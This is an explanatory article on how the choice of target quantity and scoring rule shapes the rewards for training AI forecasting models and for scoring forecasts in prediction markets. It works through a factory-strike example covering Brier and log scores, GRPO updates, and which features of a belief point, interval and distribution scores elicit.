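# Choosing the target quantity when training and rewarding AI forecasting models

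## How a forecast is turned into a reward

Forecasting means making a checkable claim about something nobody yet knows, such as next month's inflation rate or the winner of an election. Researchers now train large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read a question and some news, reason in text and give a forecast. Once the outcome is known, a formula uses the forecast and the outcome to calculate a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more common. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets work similarly, except that the number determines how much money a person or a bot receives. In all of these settings, the highest-scoring answer depends on the target quantity, which is what the organiser has chosen to score. It can be a yes/no outcome, a number or a distribution over numbers.

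### Question, resolution and formula

Setting up such a reward means deciding what to ask, what to record as the outcome, and which formula to score with. People often treat these as one decision, and a small example helps separate them. Workers at a factory are on strike. A forecaster believes the strike has a 0.6 probability of continuing, in which case the factory will ship 100,000 units this quarter, and a 0.4 probability of ending, in which case it will ship 200,000.

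Suppose a forecaster believes that shipments next quarter will be either 100 thousand, with probability 0.6, or 200 thousand, with probability 0.4. A threshold question turns the number into a yes/no question, such as "Will shipments exceed 150 thousand?", and the forecaster's honest answer is a probability of 0.4. "How large will shipments be?" asks for a point forecast, a single number, and the forecaster could honestly give more than one. The most likely figure is 100 thousand, but the average is 140 thousand, which the forecaster is certain will not happen. *Playing the score*, Jolliffe's set of slides on checking weather forecasts, describes the usual solution, in which the organiser states a directive, such as "forecast the mean", and picks a score to match. The third option is to ask for a predictive distribution, which here is the two possible figures with their probabilities. Only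 the distribution reports the forecaster's whole belief. Someone who gave probability 0.6 to 149 thousand and 0.4 to 151 thousand would also answer 0.4 to the threshold question, while expecting a very different quarter.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats event questions and numerical questions as two forms of the same underlying problem. The forecaster has a distribution over something unknown, and the question determines which part of that distribution to report.

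The resolution is the recorded outcome against which the organiser scores the forecast. For the threshold question, it would normally be 1 if the factory ships more than 150 thousand and 0 if it does not. Scoring against a 0 or 1 makes the reward depend partly on luck. A model that gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six is exactly right, yet it never earns the maximum reward, and whenever a six comes up, an answer of 1.0 scores higher. An Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026), points out that the model can instead be scored against the probability of the event. Nobody knows the true probability of most real events, so Levy used the current price on Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay 100 cents if an event happens. A price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. With that price as the resolution,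 a model that answers 0.4 earns the maximum reward whether or not the event happens. The model also learns to agree with the market, including where the market is wrong. Most other training runs use the actual outcome.

The formula still has to be chosen after the other two choices are fixed. In *GPU Forecasters* (2026), a language model predicts which of eight bins the measured speed of a piece of graphics-chip code will fall into. The paper uses three versions of the reward with the same code and measurement. The first gives credit only for naming the exact bin. The second adds a term for the probabilities over the bins, treating the bins as unrelated categories. The third uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes the order of the bins into account.

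### Scoring rules and honest answers

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a score. The standard theory is in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Suppose higher scores are better, and write $S(P,Q)$ for the average score that a forecaster who believes $Q$ expects from reporting $P$. The rule is proper if

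$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q) \quad \text{for every report } P,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. Under a strictly proper rule, then, a forecaster who wants the best expected score has exactly one way to get it, which is to report the belief.

Two strictly proper rules account for most of the work on yes/no questions. With $p$ for the stated probability and $y$ for the outcome, coded 1 or 0, they are

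$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{log score} = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Trainers put a minus sign in front of the Brier score because a lower Brier score is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a higher score is better.

For the threshold question about the factory, the forecaster expects a Brier score of $(1-p)^2$ with probability 0.4 and $p^2$ with probability 0.6:

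$$0.4(1-p)^2 + 0.6p^2 = (p-0.4)^2 + 0.24.$$

The squared term vanishes only at $p = 0.4$, so 0.4 is the best report. Its expected score is 0.24, which no choice of report can remove because it comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty about the strike. On average, a report of 0.5 would score 0.25, 0.1 would score 0.33, and 0 would score 0.40. Jolliffe and Stephenson work through the general case for any belief in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. A report of 0.4 is also best under the log score, whose expected value peaks there at about −0.67 in natural logarithms.

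Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared differences over all possible outcomes, which doubles the score for a yes/no question. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.626 for its best model, on a test set that includes questions with many possible answers. Spreading probability evenly over those answers scores 0.771, so the model beats that baseline, although 0.626 would be much worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 scores on the yes/no scale above.

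The same forecast optimizes both the Brier and log scores, but the two penalize mistakes quite differently. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that uses log scores, gives the example in its *Scores FAQ* of moving from 99% to 99.9%. Under the log score, this gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses an extra 2.3 if wrong. Under the Brier score, the extra loss would be about 0.018. A probability of zero for something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus restricts yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) clip their model's probabilities to the same range.

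A scoring rule can look sensible and still fail to reward honesty. Suppose the score equals the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the forecaster believes the strike has a 0.4 chance of ending, the expected score for reporting $p$ is $0.4p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.2p$, so the best report is 0, which feigns certainty that the strike will go on. The zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome the forecaster called likelier comes true, is a milder failure. It is proper but not strictly proper. With the same belief, every report below 0.5 has an expected score of 0.6, so the honest report does as well as any other, but the forecaster has no incentive to choose it over other reports below 0.5.

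### Calibration, sharpness and hedging

A strictly proper rule scores one forecast at a time. To judge a long run of forecasts, statisticians look at two further properties, set out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events a forecaster puts at 40%, for example, about 40% should happen. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and one can measure it without knowing any outcomes.

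A forecaster can be well calibrated while barely distinguishing one case from another. Suppose many factories are on strike and 40% of the strikes end by the deadline. A forecaster who says 0.4 for every factory is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster, who has followed the negotiations, sorts the factories into two equal groups, one with a 0.7 chance of a settlement and one with a 0.1 chance. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, but the average Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.15. Gneiting and colleagues call the first type a climatological forecaster, after the weather forecaster who always quotes the long-run average. In their simulation of 10,000 forecasts, a standard calibration check could not distinguish the climatological forecaster from an ideal one. They recommend aiming for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. A proper scoring rule rewards both sharpness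 and calibration, whereas a model rewarded for calibration alone could simply give the base rate every time.

Low sharpness can also come from hedging, a word with two meanings in this literature. In everyday speech, as Jolliffe notes, it means covering the opposite side of a bet to limit one's losses. Meteorologists have long used it for any difference between what a forecaster believes and what the forecaster reports. By that definition, a forecaster who believes 0.4 but reports 0 is hedging, even though the report is not cautious. The everyday sense is more useful for comparing rewards, so here a hedge is a report that is safer than the forecaster's belief, made to limit the loss from being wrong. Gaming is raising one's score by any means other than better information about the outcome.

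Honest uncertainty and hedging can produce the same number. The forecaster in the factory example answers 0.4 honestly, but someone who privately puts the chance at 0.1 and fears a large loss might give the same answer as a hedge, worsening their expected Brier score by 0.09. We cannot distinguish the two from a single outcome. Even a strictly proper rule only weakly discourages small hedges, since answering 0.5 instead of 0.4 worsens the expected score by only 0.01. The ambiguity is worse with point forecasts. When the organiser has asked for the mean, 140 thousand is exactly what an honest forecaster should say, even though it looks like a timid compromise between 100 and 200 thousand.

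### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. To train a forecasting model, the trainers give it a question and information from before a cutoff date, or let it search for that information itself. The model answers the question several times. Each answer, together with the reasoning that led to it, is called a rollout. Rollouts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Once the outcome is known, the trainers score each rollout and adjust the model to make the reasoning and answers in higher-scoring rollouts more likely and those in lower-scoring ones less likely.

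The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. It compares each rollout's reward with those of the other rollouts on the same question, so it needs no separate model to estimate the expected reward. The original version subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Many forecasting researchers leave out the division because it can change which probability receives the highest reward. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average does not change the expected direction of the update.

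The table compares four rollouts on the factory's threshold question, with reports of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The reward is minus the Brier score, and the table gives each reward minus the group's average. A positive number makes that rollout more likely. The last column weights the two cases by their probabilities, assuming the strike's true chance of ending is 0.4.

| Report | Strike ends | Strike goes on | Weighted average |
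|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.355 | +0.145 | −0.055 |
| 0.3 | −0.035 | +0.065 | +0.025 |
| 0.4 | +0.095 | −0.005 | +0.035 |
| 0.6 | +0.295 | −0.205 | −0.005 |

If the strike ends, the update most strongly reinforces the report of 0.6, and if it goes on, the report of 0.1. Both are wrong, and the best report comes out ahead only on average. Training therefore needs many questions, and a proper scoring rule guarantees little about any single update. Turtel and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of scoring rules, sampled eight rollouts per question over 200 training steps. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) also used eight per question, with 64 questions at each of 33 steps, for a total of nearly 17,000 rollouts. Its reward was one minus the Brier score, and the added one has no effect because it cancels when the group's average is subtracted.

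Ye and colleagues split a model's shortfall into an information gap, the loss from not finding all the relevant evidence, and a reporting gap, the loss from stating a probability that does not match the evidence it did find. Reducing either gap raises the expected reward under a strictly proper rule, which is highest when the model reports honestly on the evidence it has, and which increases with better evidence. In the factory example, a model could improve by learning to say 0.4 when the news supports 0.4, or by finding the article on the state of the negotiations.

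*FutureWorld* (2026) is a live environment that takes its rewards from real outcomes as they arrive. Waiting for real events takes time, so most projects instead use events that have already resolved and try to hide the answer from the model. *Do Your Own Research*, for example, accepted only questions whose cutoff and resolution came after the underlying model's release, so that the answer could not be in its training data.

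### Why most training has used yes/no questions

This procedure does not require a yes/no question. Yet Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, observed that recent training work had concentrated on binary outcomes, and that researchers often converted other kinds of question into binary form. Evaluation has also tended toward binary questions. Metaculus presents the numerical questions in its FutureEval benchmark, which bots answer with full probability distributions, as a feature that distinguishes it from other benchmarks.

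Yes/no questions are common in large part because prediction markets publish thousands of them, each with a written question, a closing date and a recorded result. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 training questions from Polymarket and another 100,000 generated automatically in a similar format. Markets also provide a price at the moment of the forecast, which researchers can use as a human benchmark or to filter questions. *Do Your Own Research* kept only questions priced between 10 and 90 cents, to exclude those whose outcome traders already considered nearly certain.

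Yes/no questions are also easier to resolve. If the factory's shipments are 198 thousand units in one record and 203 thousand in another, a point forecast has no clear resolution, but the answer to "more than 150 thousand?" is yes in both. The rewards are also bounded, since a Brier score on a yes/no question lies between 0 and 1. Turtel and colleagues (2025) note that this limit made it much safer to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation than it would be with an unbounded numerical loss. With an unbounded loss, a single point forecast that is wrong by a factor of a thousand could outweigh everything else in the batch.

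This kind of training handles numerical quantities by turning them into yes-or-no questions about thresholds. One example question in the 2026 comparison is whether US consumer prices would rise by at least 4.0% over the year to March 2026. Lee and colleagues consider such conversions relatively easy, but leave open whether training directly on numbers would work better. How much information a conversion preserves depends on the threshold the question writer chooses. In the factory example, a threshold of 90 thousand gets an answer of 1, which teaches the model nothing about the strike. Any threshold from 100 thousand up to just under 200 thousand gets 0.4, and no single one of those answers shows that the two possible outcomes are 100 thousand units apart.

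## What rewards for yes/no answers and single numbers ask for

A yes/no answer or a single number leaves out most of what a forecaster believes, so the reward determines which part the forecaster has reason to report. Statisticians call a feature of a belief, such as an event's probability or a quantity's mean, elicitable if some scoring rule makes reporting that feature the uniquely best choice. The idea goes back to Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham named it in 2008. A trainer who picks a scoring rule because it is familiar also picks which feature the forecaster is rewarded for reporting, perhaps without noticing.

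### Right calls and probabilities

The simplest reward for a yes/no question is the zero-one score, which is 1 for the right call and 0 for the wrong one. Frongillo and Waggoner explain in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that this score elicits only the most likely answer. In the factory's threshold question, the chance of a yes is 0.4, so the best call is "no", and it would still be "no" if the chance were 0.01.

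The same reward distorts a model's probabilities if they are its chances of picking each answer. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability $p$ and "no" otherwise. Its average reward is then the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is the dishonest score from the previous section. For the factory, that score is highest at $p = 0$, so training pushes the model toward saying "no" every time, as if it were certain. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of reward to produce overconfidence, though they did not measure it. Their models route legal documents.

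They also describe a correction, which they credit to an open-source developer. The trainer subtracts from the reward the probability that the model gave to the answer it picked. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.4 and the model says "yes" with probability 0.2. Then a "yes" earns $0.4 - 0.2 = +0.2$ on average and a "no" earns $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so "yes" becomes more common. Once the model says "yes" with probability 0.4, both averages are zero and training no longer shifts that probability on average. Antunes and colleagues show that, on average, these updates follow the gradient of the Brier score.

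A proper score for a yes/no question is really a score for a mean. With the outcome coded 1 or 0, the mean is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4$, the probability itself, and the Brier score is the squared error of that number. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviews a 1971 theorem by Savage that describes the whole family. Draw a convex curve $\phi$, one that bends upward like a bowl, and the straight line that touches it at the report $x$. Under mild conditions, a penalty makes the mean an optimal report exactly when it equals the height of some such curve above its line at the outcome $y$:

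$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \big[\phi(x) + (y-x)\,\phi'(x)\big].$$

If the curve has no straight stretches, the mean is the only optimal report. Setting $\phi(x) = x^2$ gives squared error, and $\phi(x) = x\log x + (1-x)\log(1-x)$ gives the log score with its sign reversed.

### What a threshold discards

A proper score rewards an honest probability on a threshold question, but the answer records only which side of the threshold the outcome fell on. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 that the factory ships more than 150 thousand units. The Brier score is 0.16 if it ships 149 thousand and 0.36 if it ships 151 thousand, but it is still 0.36 if it ships 500 thousand. Slightly different records of the shipments usually give the same yes/no answer, which makes the question easier to resolve, but records of 149 thousand and 151 thousand give different answers.

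We can work out roughly how much a model loses by learning from thresholds. Imagine many similar factories whose shipments follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a known standard deviation of 30 thousand and an unknown average, which the model has to learn. Each resolved question gives it either the exact figure or only a yes or no. When the threshold lies $z$ standard deviations from the true average, a yes/no outcome carries, in large samples, the fraction

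$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,(1-\Phi(z))}$$

of the information in the exact figure, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of it. With the threshold exactly at the average, the fraction is 0.64, so about 1.6 yes/no outcomes are worth one exact figure. That is a modest price. At two standard deviations, which here means 60 thousand units too high or too low, it takes 7.6 outcomes, and at three it takes 69. Nearly all the answers are then the same, and the model learns little from another "no".

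Question writers can limit this loss by avoiding lopsided questions. A filter like the one in *Do Your Own Research*, which dropped questions that the market priced outside 10 to 90 cents, would keep the figure below about 3 in this example if prices matched the true probabilities. The calculation also understates the loss from using thresholds, because it assumes the spread is known. If the model has to learn the spread too, a single fixed threshold cannot distinguish a higher average from a wider bell curve.

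Discarding the size of the outcome can still be the right choice. If the factory's customer only cares whether it gets 150 thousand units, a yes/no question at that threshold measures what matters to the customer. The bounded reward also protects training from extreme outcomes as well as wild forecasts. Counting in thousands of units, a point forecast of 140 has a squared error of 121 if the outcome is 151 and 129,600 if it is 500. A single outcome of 500, whether real or a typing error in the record, would therefore add more to the total error than a thousand outcomes of 151.

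### Which number each formula elicits

When the target is a point forecast, the best report is whatever number minimizes the expected penalty, and that depends heavily on the formula. For squared error, write $\mu$ for the mean of the forecaster's belief about the outcome $Y$. Then

$$E\,(x-Y)^2 = (x-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The variance does not depend on the report, so the best report is the mean. For the factory, the expected squared error is $(x-140)^2 + 2400$, so the forecaster should report 140 thousand.

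Under absolute error, $|x-y|$, the best forecast is instead the median, the point where the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side. Raising the forecast by one unit adds one unit of error if the outcome is below it and removes one if the outcome is above it. In the factory example, the outcome is 100 thousand with probability 0.6 and 200 thousand with probability 0.4, so lowering a forecast between those values by one unit reduces the expected error by 0.2 units. The best report is therefore 100 thousand, which has an expected error of 40 thousand, compared with 48 thousand for a report of 140 thousand.

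Pinball loss at level $\alpha$ gives a penalty of $\alpha$ per unit when the forecast is too low and $1-\alpha$ per unit when it is too high. By the same argument, the forecaster should report the $\alpha$-quantile, the number for which the probability of an outcome at or below it is $\alpha$. The median is the 0.5-quantile. At level 0.9, the penalty for an underestimate is nine times the penalty for an equally large overestimate, and the factory forecaster should say 200.

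The effect of percentage errors on forecasts is harder to predict, partly because people use similar names for two different formulas. Dividing the absolute error by the outcome pulls forecasts down, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. Gneiting shows that the best report is the median of an adjusted belief, made by dividing each outcome's probability by the outcome and rescaling the results to add up to one. For the factory, $0.6/100$ is three times $0.4/200$, so the adjusted belief puts 0.75 on the lower figure and the best report is 100. It would stay at 100 even if the strike had a 0.6 chance of ending, which would make the ordinary median 200.

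Dividing by the forecast has the opposite effect. The error from an overestimate can then never exceed 100%, and the adjusted belief multiplies each probability by the outcome. For the factory, $0.6 \times 100 = 60$ is less than $0.4 \times 200 = 80$, so the best report is 200. The choice of divisor matters in business, where dividing by the outcome is popular. Gneiting collects three surveys of companies, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44 to 52% of respondents used that measure. He warns that it tends to support severe underforecasts.

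The last common formula gives a fixed reward if the forecast is within a set tolerance of the outcome. The best report is then the number most likely to be within that tolerance of the outcome. With a tolerance of 10 thousand, any number from 90 to 110 thousand gets the reward with probability 0.6. With a tolerance of 50 thousand, the best report is 150 thousand, which is 50 thousand from both possible outcomes, so the forecaster is certain to get the reward without knowing anything about how the strike will end.

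| Penalty | Feature elicited | Best report for the factory (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 140 |
| Absolute error | Median | 100 |
| Pinball loss at level 0.9 | 0.9-quantile | 200 |
| Absolute error divided by outcome | Median of a belief tilted toward low outcomes | 100 |
| Absolute error divided by forecast | Median of a belief tilted toward high outcomes | 200 |
| Miss by more than 10 | Centre of the likeliest band | Any number from 90 to 110 |
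| Miss by more than 50 | Centre of the likeliest band | 150 |

### Guessing at the metric

Someone told only to predict the number has to guess which row of this table applies. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who pointed out that surveys of economic forecasters ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some respondents may give a mean and others a median or another quantile. Two forecasters with identical beliefs about the factory could then answer 100 and 140, and an analyst might think they disagree.

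Scoring single-number forecasts with an arbitrarily chosen formula can produce absurd rankings. Gneiting shows this with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts for a volatile asset whose long-run average value is 1. A statistician who knows the process behind the data forecasts the true mean each day, an optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 compared with 0.97. The pessimist also ranks first when the absolute error is divided by the outcome, and the optimist ranks first when it is divided by the forecast.

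Gneiting then adds a forecaster who has the statistician's knowledge and tailors each forecast to the formula. This forecaster matches the statistician under squared error and beats all three rivals under the other formulas. When the error is divided by the outcome, the tailored forecaster submits one ten-billionth every day and scores 1.00, where lower is better. The statistician scores about 258,000, because some outcomes are so close to zero that any reasonable forecast is wrong by an enormous percentage. Anybody could game the formula this way without knowing anything about the asset.

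Gneiting recommends either announcing the scoring formula in advance or, as Jolliffe describes, telling forecasters which feature of their probability distribution to report, such as the mean or median, and using a formula that rewards reporting it. If a competition uses several formulas that reward different features, entrants should be able to submit a different number for each.

A language model in training does not need such an announcement, because the rewards move its answers toward the feature that the formula elicits. But those answers can cause problems when someone else uses them. A model trained on absolute error should answer 100 for the factory. If an evaluator then applies squared error, the expected penalty is 4,000, compared with 2,400 for an answer of 140, even if the model's belief about the strike is perfect.

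Many formulas elicit the mean, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, so naming the feature does not settle which formula to use. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) cites a result by Patton that the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can depend on the formula even with unlimited data. In the factory example, squared error and $y/x - \log(y/x) - 1$, a member of Savage's family that economists use for volatile quantities, both give the lowest expected penalty at the mean, 140. Suppose one forecaster says 100 and another says 185. Under squared error, the first is better because it is 40 from the mean and the second is 45 away. Under the other formula, the expected penalties exceed the minimum by 0.064 for the first and 0.035 for the second, so the second is better. A model in training has not yet reached the best answer, so the choice of formula affects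 which of its mistakes the updates discourage most.

### Uncertainty and the limits of elicitation

None of these point rewards gives a forecaster a better score for stating uncertainty. Under squared error, the factory forecaster and someone who is certain that shipments will be 140 thousand should both report 140. The certain forecaster will get a better score if right, so the reward does encourage a model to find better information. But a model that writes "140, although the real figure will be 100 or 200" gets the same score as one that writes only "140". Asking for a full distribution makes no difference if the trainer scores only its mean. Gneiting proves that such a score is proper, but it is not strictly proper, because every distribution with a mean of 140 gets the same score.

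Asking for the variance as a separate number and rewarding that too would not fix this, because no formula can elicit the variance alone. If some penalty did, a forecaster who is certain of 100, and so has a variance of zero, would minimize the expected penalty by reporting 0. So would a forecaster who is certain of 200. The factory forecaster's expected penalty for any report is 0.6 times the first forecaster's plus 0.4 times the second's, so reporting 0 would minimize it too. But the factory forecaster's variance is 2,400, so the penalty does not elicit the variance.

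This is a case of Osband's general condition. If two beliefs have the same value of an elicitable feature, any mixture of the two must also have that value. Means and quantiles satisfy this condition, but the variance does not.

The variance does become elicitable together with the mean. The trainer asks for two numbers, a forecast $m_1$ of the quantity and a forecast $m_2$ of its square, and adds up the two squared errors:

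$$(m_1 - y)^2 + (m_2 - y^2)^2.$$

Each term elicits its own mean, and the variance is $m_2 - m_1^2$. For the factory, the honest reports are 140 and 22,000, which give $22{,}000 - 19{,}600 = 2{,}400$, or a standard deviation of about 49 thousand. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) works through the same pair as an example of adding scores. The forecaster could also report the mean and variance directly and let the trainer convert them, a step that Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, trace to Osband. The second term would be far larger than the first because it involves squares of squares, but the trainer can shrink it by any constant factor without changing the honest answer. The two numbers still do not show that 140 itself is impossible, because a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would produce the same report.

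Expected shortfall, which matters for rare disasters, also has to be forecast with a second number. It is the average outcome in the worst part of a distribution, such as the worst 5%. Gneiting proved that no formula elicits it alone, but Fissler and Ziegel proved that, under mild conditions, a suitable formula elicits it jointly with the quantile at which that worst part begins. A trainer can therefore reward a model for forecasting the average result in the worst 5% of quarters, provided the model also has to forecast the cutoff for those quarters.

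The most likely value, or mode, is harder to elicit. If a question has a limited list of answers, rewarding an exact match elicits the mode. The factory forecaster, with only two possible figures, would say 100. For a continuous quantity, an exact match has probability zero, so the trainer has to allow a tolerance, and the reward then elicits the centre of the band of that width most likely to contain the outcome. Gneiting left open whether another formula could elicit the mode itself. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no formula works for every possible density. His proof relied on densities with tall spikes so thin that almost no outcomes fall in them, so a formula might still have worked for better-behaved densities. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved that no formula works even for continuous densities with a single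 peak.

Their argument uses beliefs that are almost flat. If a density is nearly level over an interval except for a very slight peak, moving that peak to another point moves the mode but hardly changes the probabilities, so the expected penalties hardly change either. Taking this reasoning to its limit, they show that a formula that elicited the mode would have to give every report the same penalty, which is a contradiction.

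The two-number trick does not help with the mode. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) proves that, for smooth densities with a single highest point, the mode cannot be calculated from any finite list of well-behaved features. Frongillo and Waggoner list the same question as open for densities that have no other peaks, even lower ones.

A trainer can come close by making the tolerance small, but rewards then become rare. If the belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 thousand, even the best forecast lands within 1 thousand of the outcome only about 3% of the time. GRPO compares rollouts on the same question, so a question on which every rollout misses provides no training signal.

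### The same choices in prediction markets

Designers of prediction markets also have to choose a feature when they write contracts. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, distinguish three designs. A winner-take-all contract is the yes/no kind that Polymarket sells, and its price gives a probability. An index contract pays an amount proportional to a number, and its price gives the mean. In a spread contract, the price is fixed and traders bid on the cutoff. If winners double their money and losers get nothing, the bet is fair only when the outcome is as likely to be above the cutoff as below it, so the cutoff gives the median.

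If every trader shared the factory forecaster's belief and demanded no extra payment for bearing risk, a contract paying \$1 if shipments exceed 150 thousand would cost 40 cents. An index contract paying \$1 per thousand units would cost \$140. The cutoff in an even-money spread contract would settle at 100 thousand. Wolfers and Zitzewitz consider the assumption about risk reasonable for the small sums people usually bet in such markets. The Iowa Electronic Market used an index contract when it opened in 1988, paying 2.5 cents for each percentage point of the popular vote that a presidential candidate won. A price of \$1.25 therefore corresponded to an expected vote share of 50%.

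A market can also calculate traders' payments directly from one of the penalties above. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) describes a "median market", in which each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and receives the reduction in absolute error. Suppose the market stands at 140 and a trader moves it to 100. The trader gains 40 if the strike goes on and loses 40 if it ends, for an expected profit of 8. A trader who moved the forecast back to 140 would lose 8 on average, even though 140 is the mean.

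Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest two ways for markets to recover the uncertainty that a single number leaves out. One is to run a second index contract that pays according to the square of the number, the same device that makes the variance elicitable. The other is to change the odds in a spread contract. If a contract costs \$4 and pays \$5 when the outcome falls below the cutoff, traders will bid the cutoff to the point where they see a four-fifths chance of winning, which is the 0.8-quantile and also the optimum for pinball loss at level 0.8.

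The third approach is to open many threshold contracts on the same number. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank did this in their Economic Derivatives market, which offered ten to twenty winner-take-all contracts on each upcoming economic statistic. Together the prices approximate the whole distribution, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz used them to calculate how uncertain the traders were. For monthly retail sales, the prices implied an average miss of 0.34 percentage points, and the actual average miss was 0.46. For an index of business confidence, the implied miss was 1.58 points and the actual miss was 1.07. Wolfers and Zitzewitz judged the implied uncertainty to be about the right size, though they had only a year of data. A single contract would have given one probability and no estimate of the likely miss.

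## What rewards for intervals and full distributions ask for

A forecaster who reports only that next quarter's shipments will be 140 thousand doesn't indicate how far off that figure might be. Organisers who want to measure this uncertainty usually ask for an interval, such as a range that should contain the outcome with probability 90%, or for the whole predictive distribution. These reports also give forecasters more ways to score well without knowing much than a single number does.

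### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of a forecaster's 90% intervals that contain the outcome. It is a natural check on the intervals but a bad reward, because a forecaster can reach 90% coverage without knowing anything about the subject. Asked about the output of ten factories, for example, a forecaster can answer "between zero and 10 million units" for nine of them and "between one and two units" for the tenth.

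Adding a width penalty to a reward for coverage can lead the least certain forecasters to report a single number, as if they were certain. Suppose an interval earns one point if it contains the outcome and loses 0.01 points per thousand units of width. If the forecaster's belief is a bell curve, the best interval is 33 thousand wide for a standard deviation of 10 thousand, and 45 thousand wide for a standard deviation of 30 thousand. For a standard deviation of 50 thousand, the best interval has no width at all, because any added width loses more points than it is expected to gain through coverage. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a version of this paradox, which they credit to J. O. Berger, and conclude that a fair comparison needs intervals with the same nominal coverage or the same width.

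Even then, coverage and average width can mislead. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a series that alternates between calm and volatile periods, using three methods whose 95% intervals all had close to the right coverage. Intervals taken from the true distribution had an average width of 4.00. The narrowest intervals averaged 3.79, but they were wider than necessary in calm periods, when extra coverage adds little width, and shrank to a single point when the series was most volatile and a realistic range mattered most. A user who chose by coverage and average width would have picked the method that produced them.

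The interval score, which goes back to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, avoids this by charging for the size of a miss. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, the penalty is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from the outcome to the interval}),$$

where the distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome. At 90%, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs as much as 20 units of width. In the simulation, the intervals from the true distribution had an average penalty of 9.55, against 10.64 for the narrower ones.

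If a forecaster's belief about shipments is a bell curve with a mean of 140 thousand and a standard deviation of 30 thousand, the 90% interval that matches this belief runs from about 91 to 189 thousand. Its expected penalty is 124, with 99 from width and 25 from misses. Halving the interval's width raises the expected penalty to 188, mostly from misses, and doubling it raises the penalty to 198, nearly all from width. The trick with the ten factories now incurs a penalty of 10,000 for each of the nine enormous intervals.

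A good interval score does not mean that the intervals have their stated coverage. *Fusion Gains Depend on the Implementation and the Calibration Target* (2026) compares forecasting methods on 18 tasks after widening each method's intervals until, with probability 90%, they should contain every observation in a new group. Single observations then fall inside far more often than 90% of the time. In the median task, the nominal 90% intervals covered between 99.5% and 99.9% of outcomes. Width accounted for most of the interval score, so a comparison of this kind mainly rewards the method whose intervals needed the least widening.

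### Which intervals a score can elicit

For a 90% interval, the interval score is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses at levels 0.05 and 0.95, so the best report is the equal-tailed interval, which runs from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, show that many other scores elicit the same interval. Among them, the interval score is essentially the only one that treats both ends alike and stays the same when the outcome and the interval shift by the same amount.

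Two intervals of different widths can have the same expected value under this score, as one of their examples shows. A count will be 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the forecaster must give an 80% interval. The interval from 1 to 2 has a width of 1 and an expected miss penalty of 2. The interval from 0 to 3 has a width of 3 and never misses. Both have an expected score of 3, so the forecaster can choose either, although the first covers 80% of outcomes and the second covers 100%. An auditor who tests for exactly 80% coverage could therefore reject an honest forecaster who chose the wider interval.

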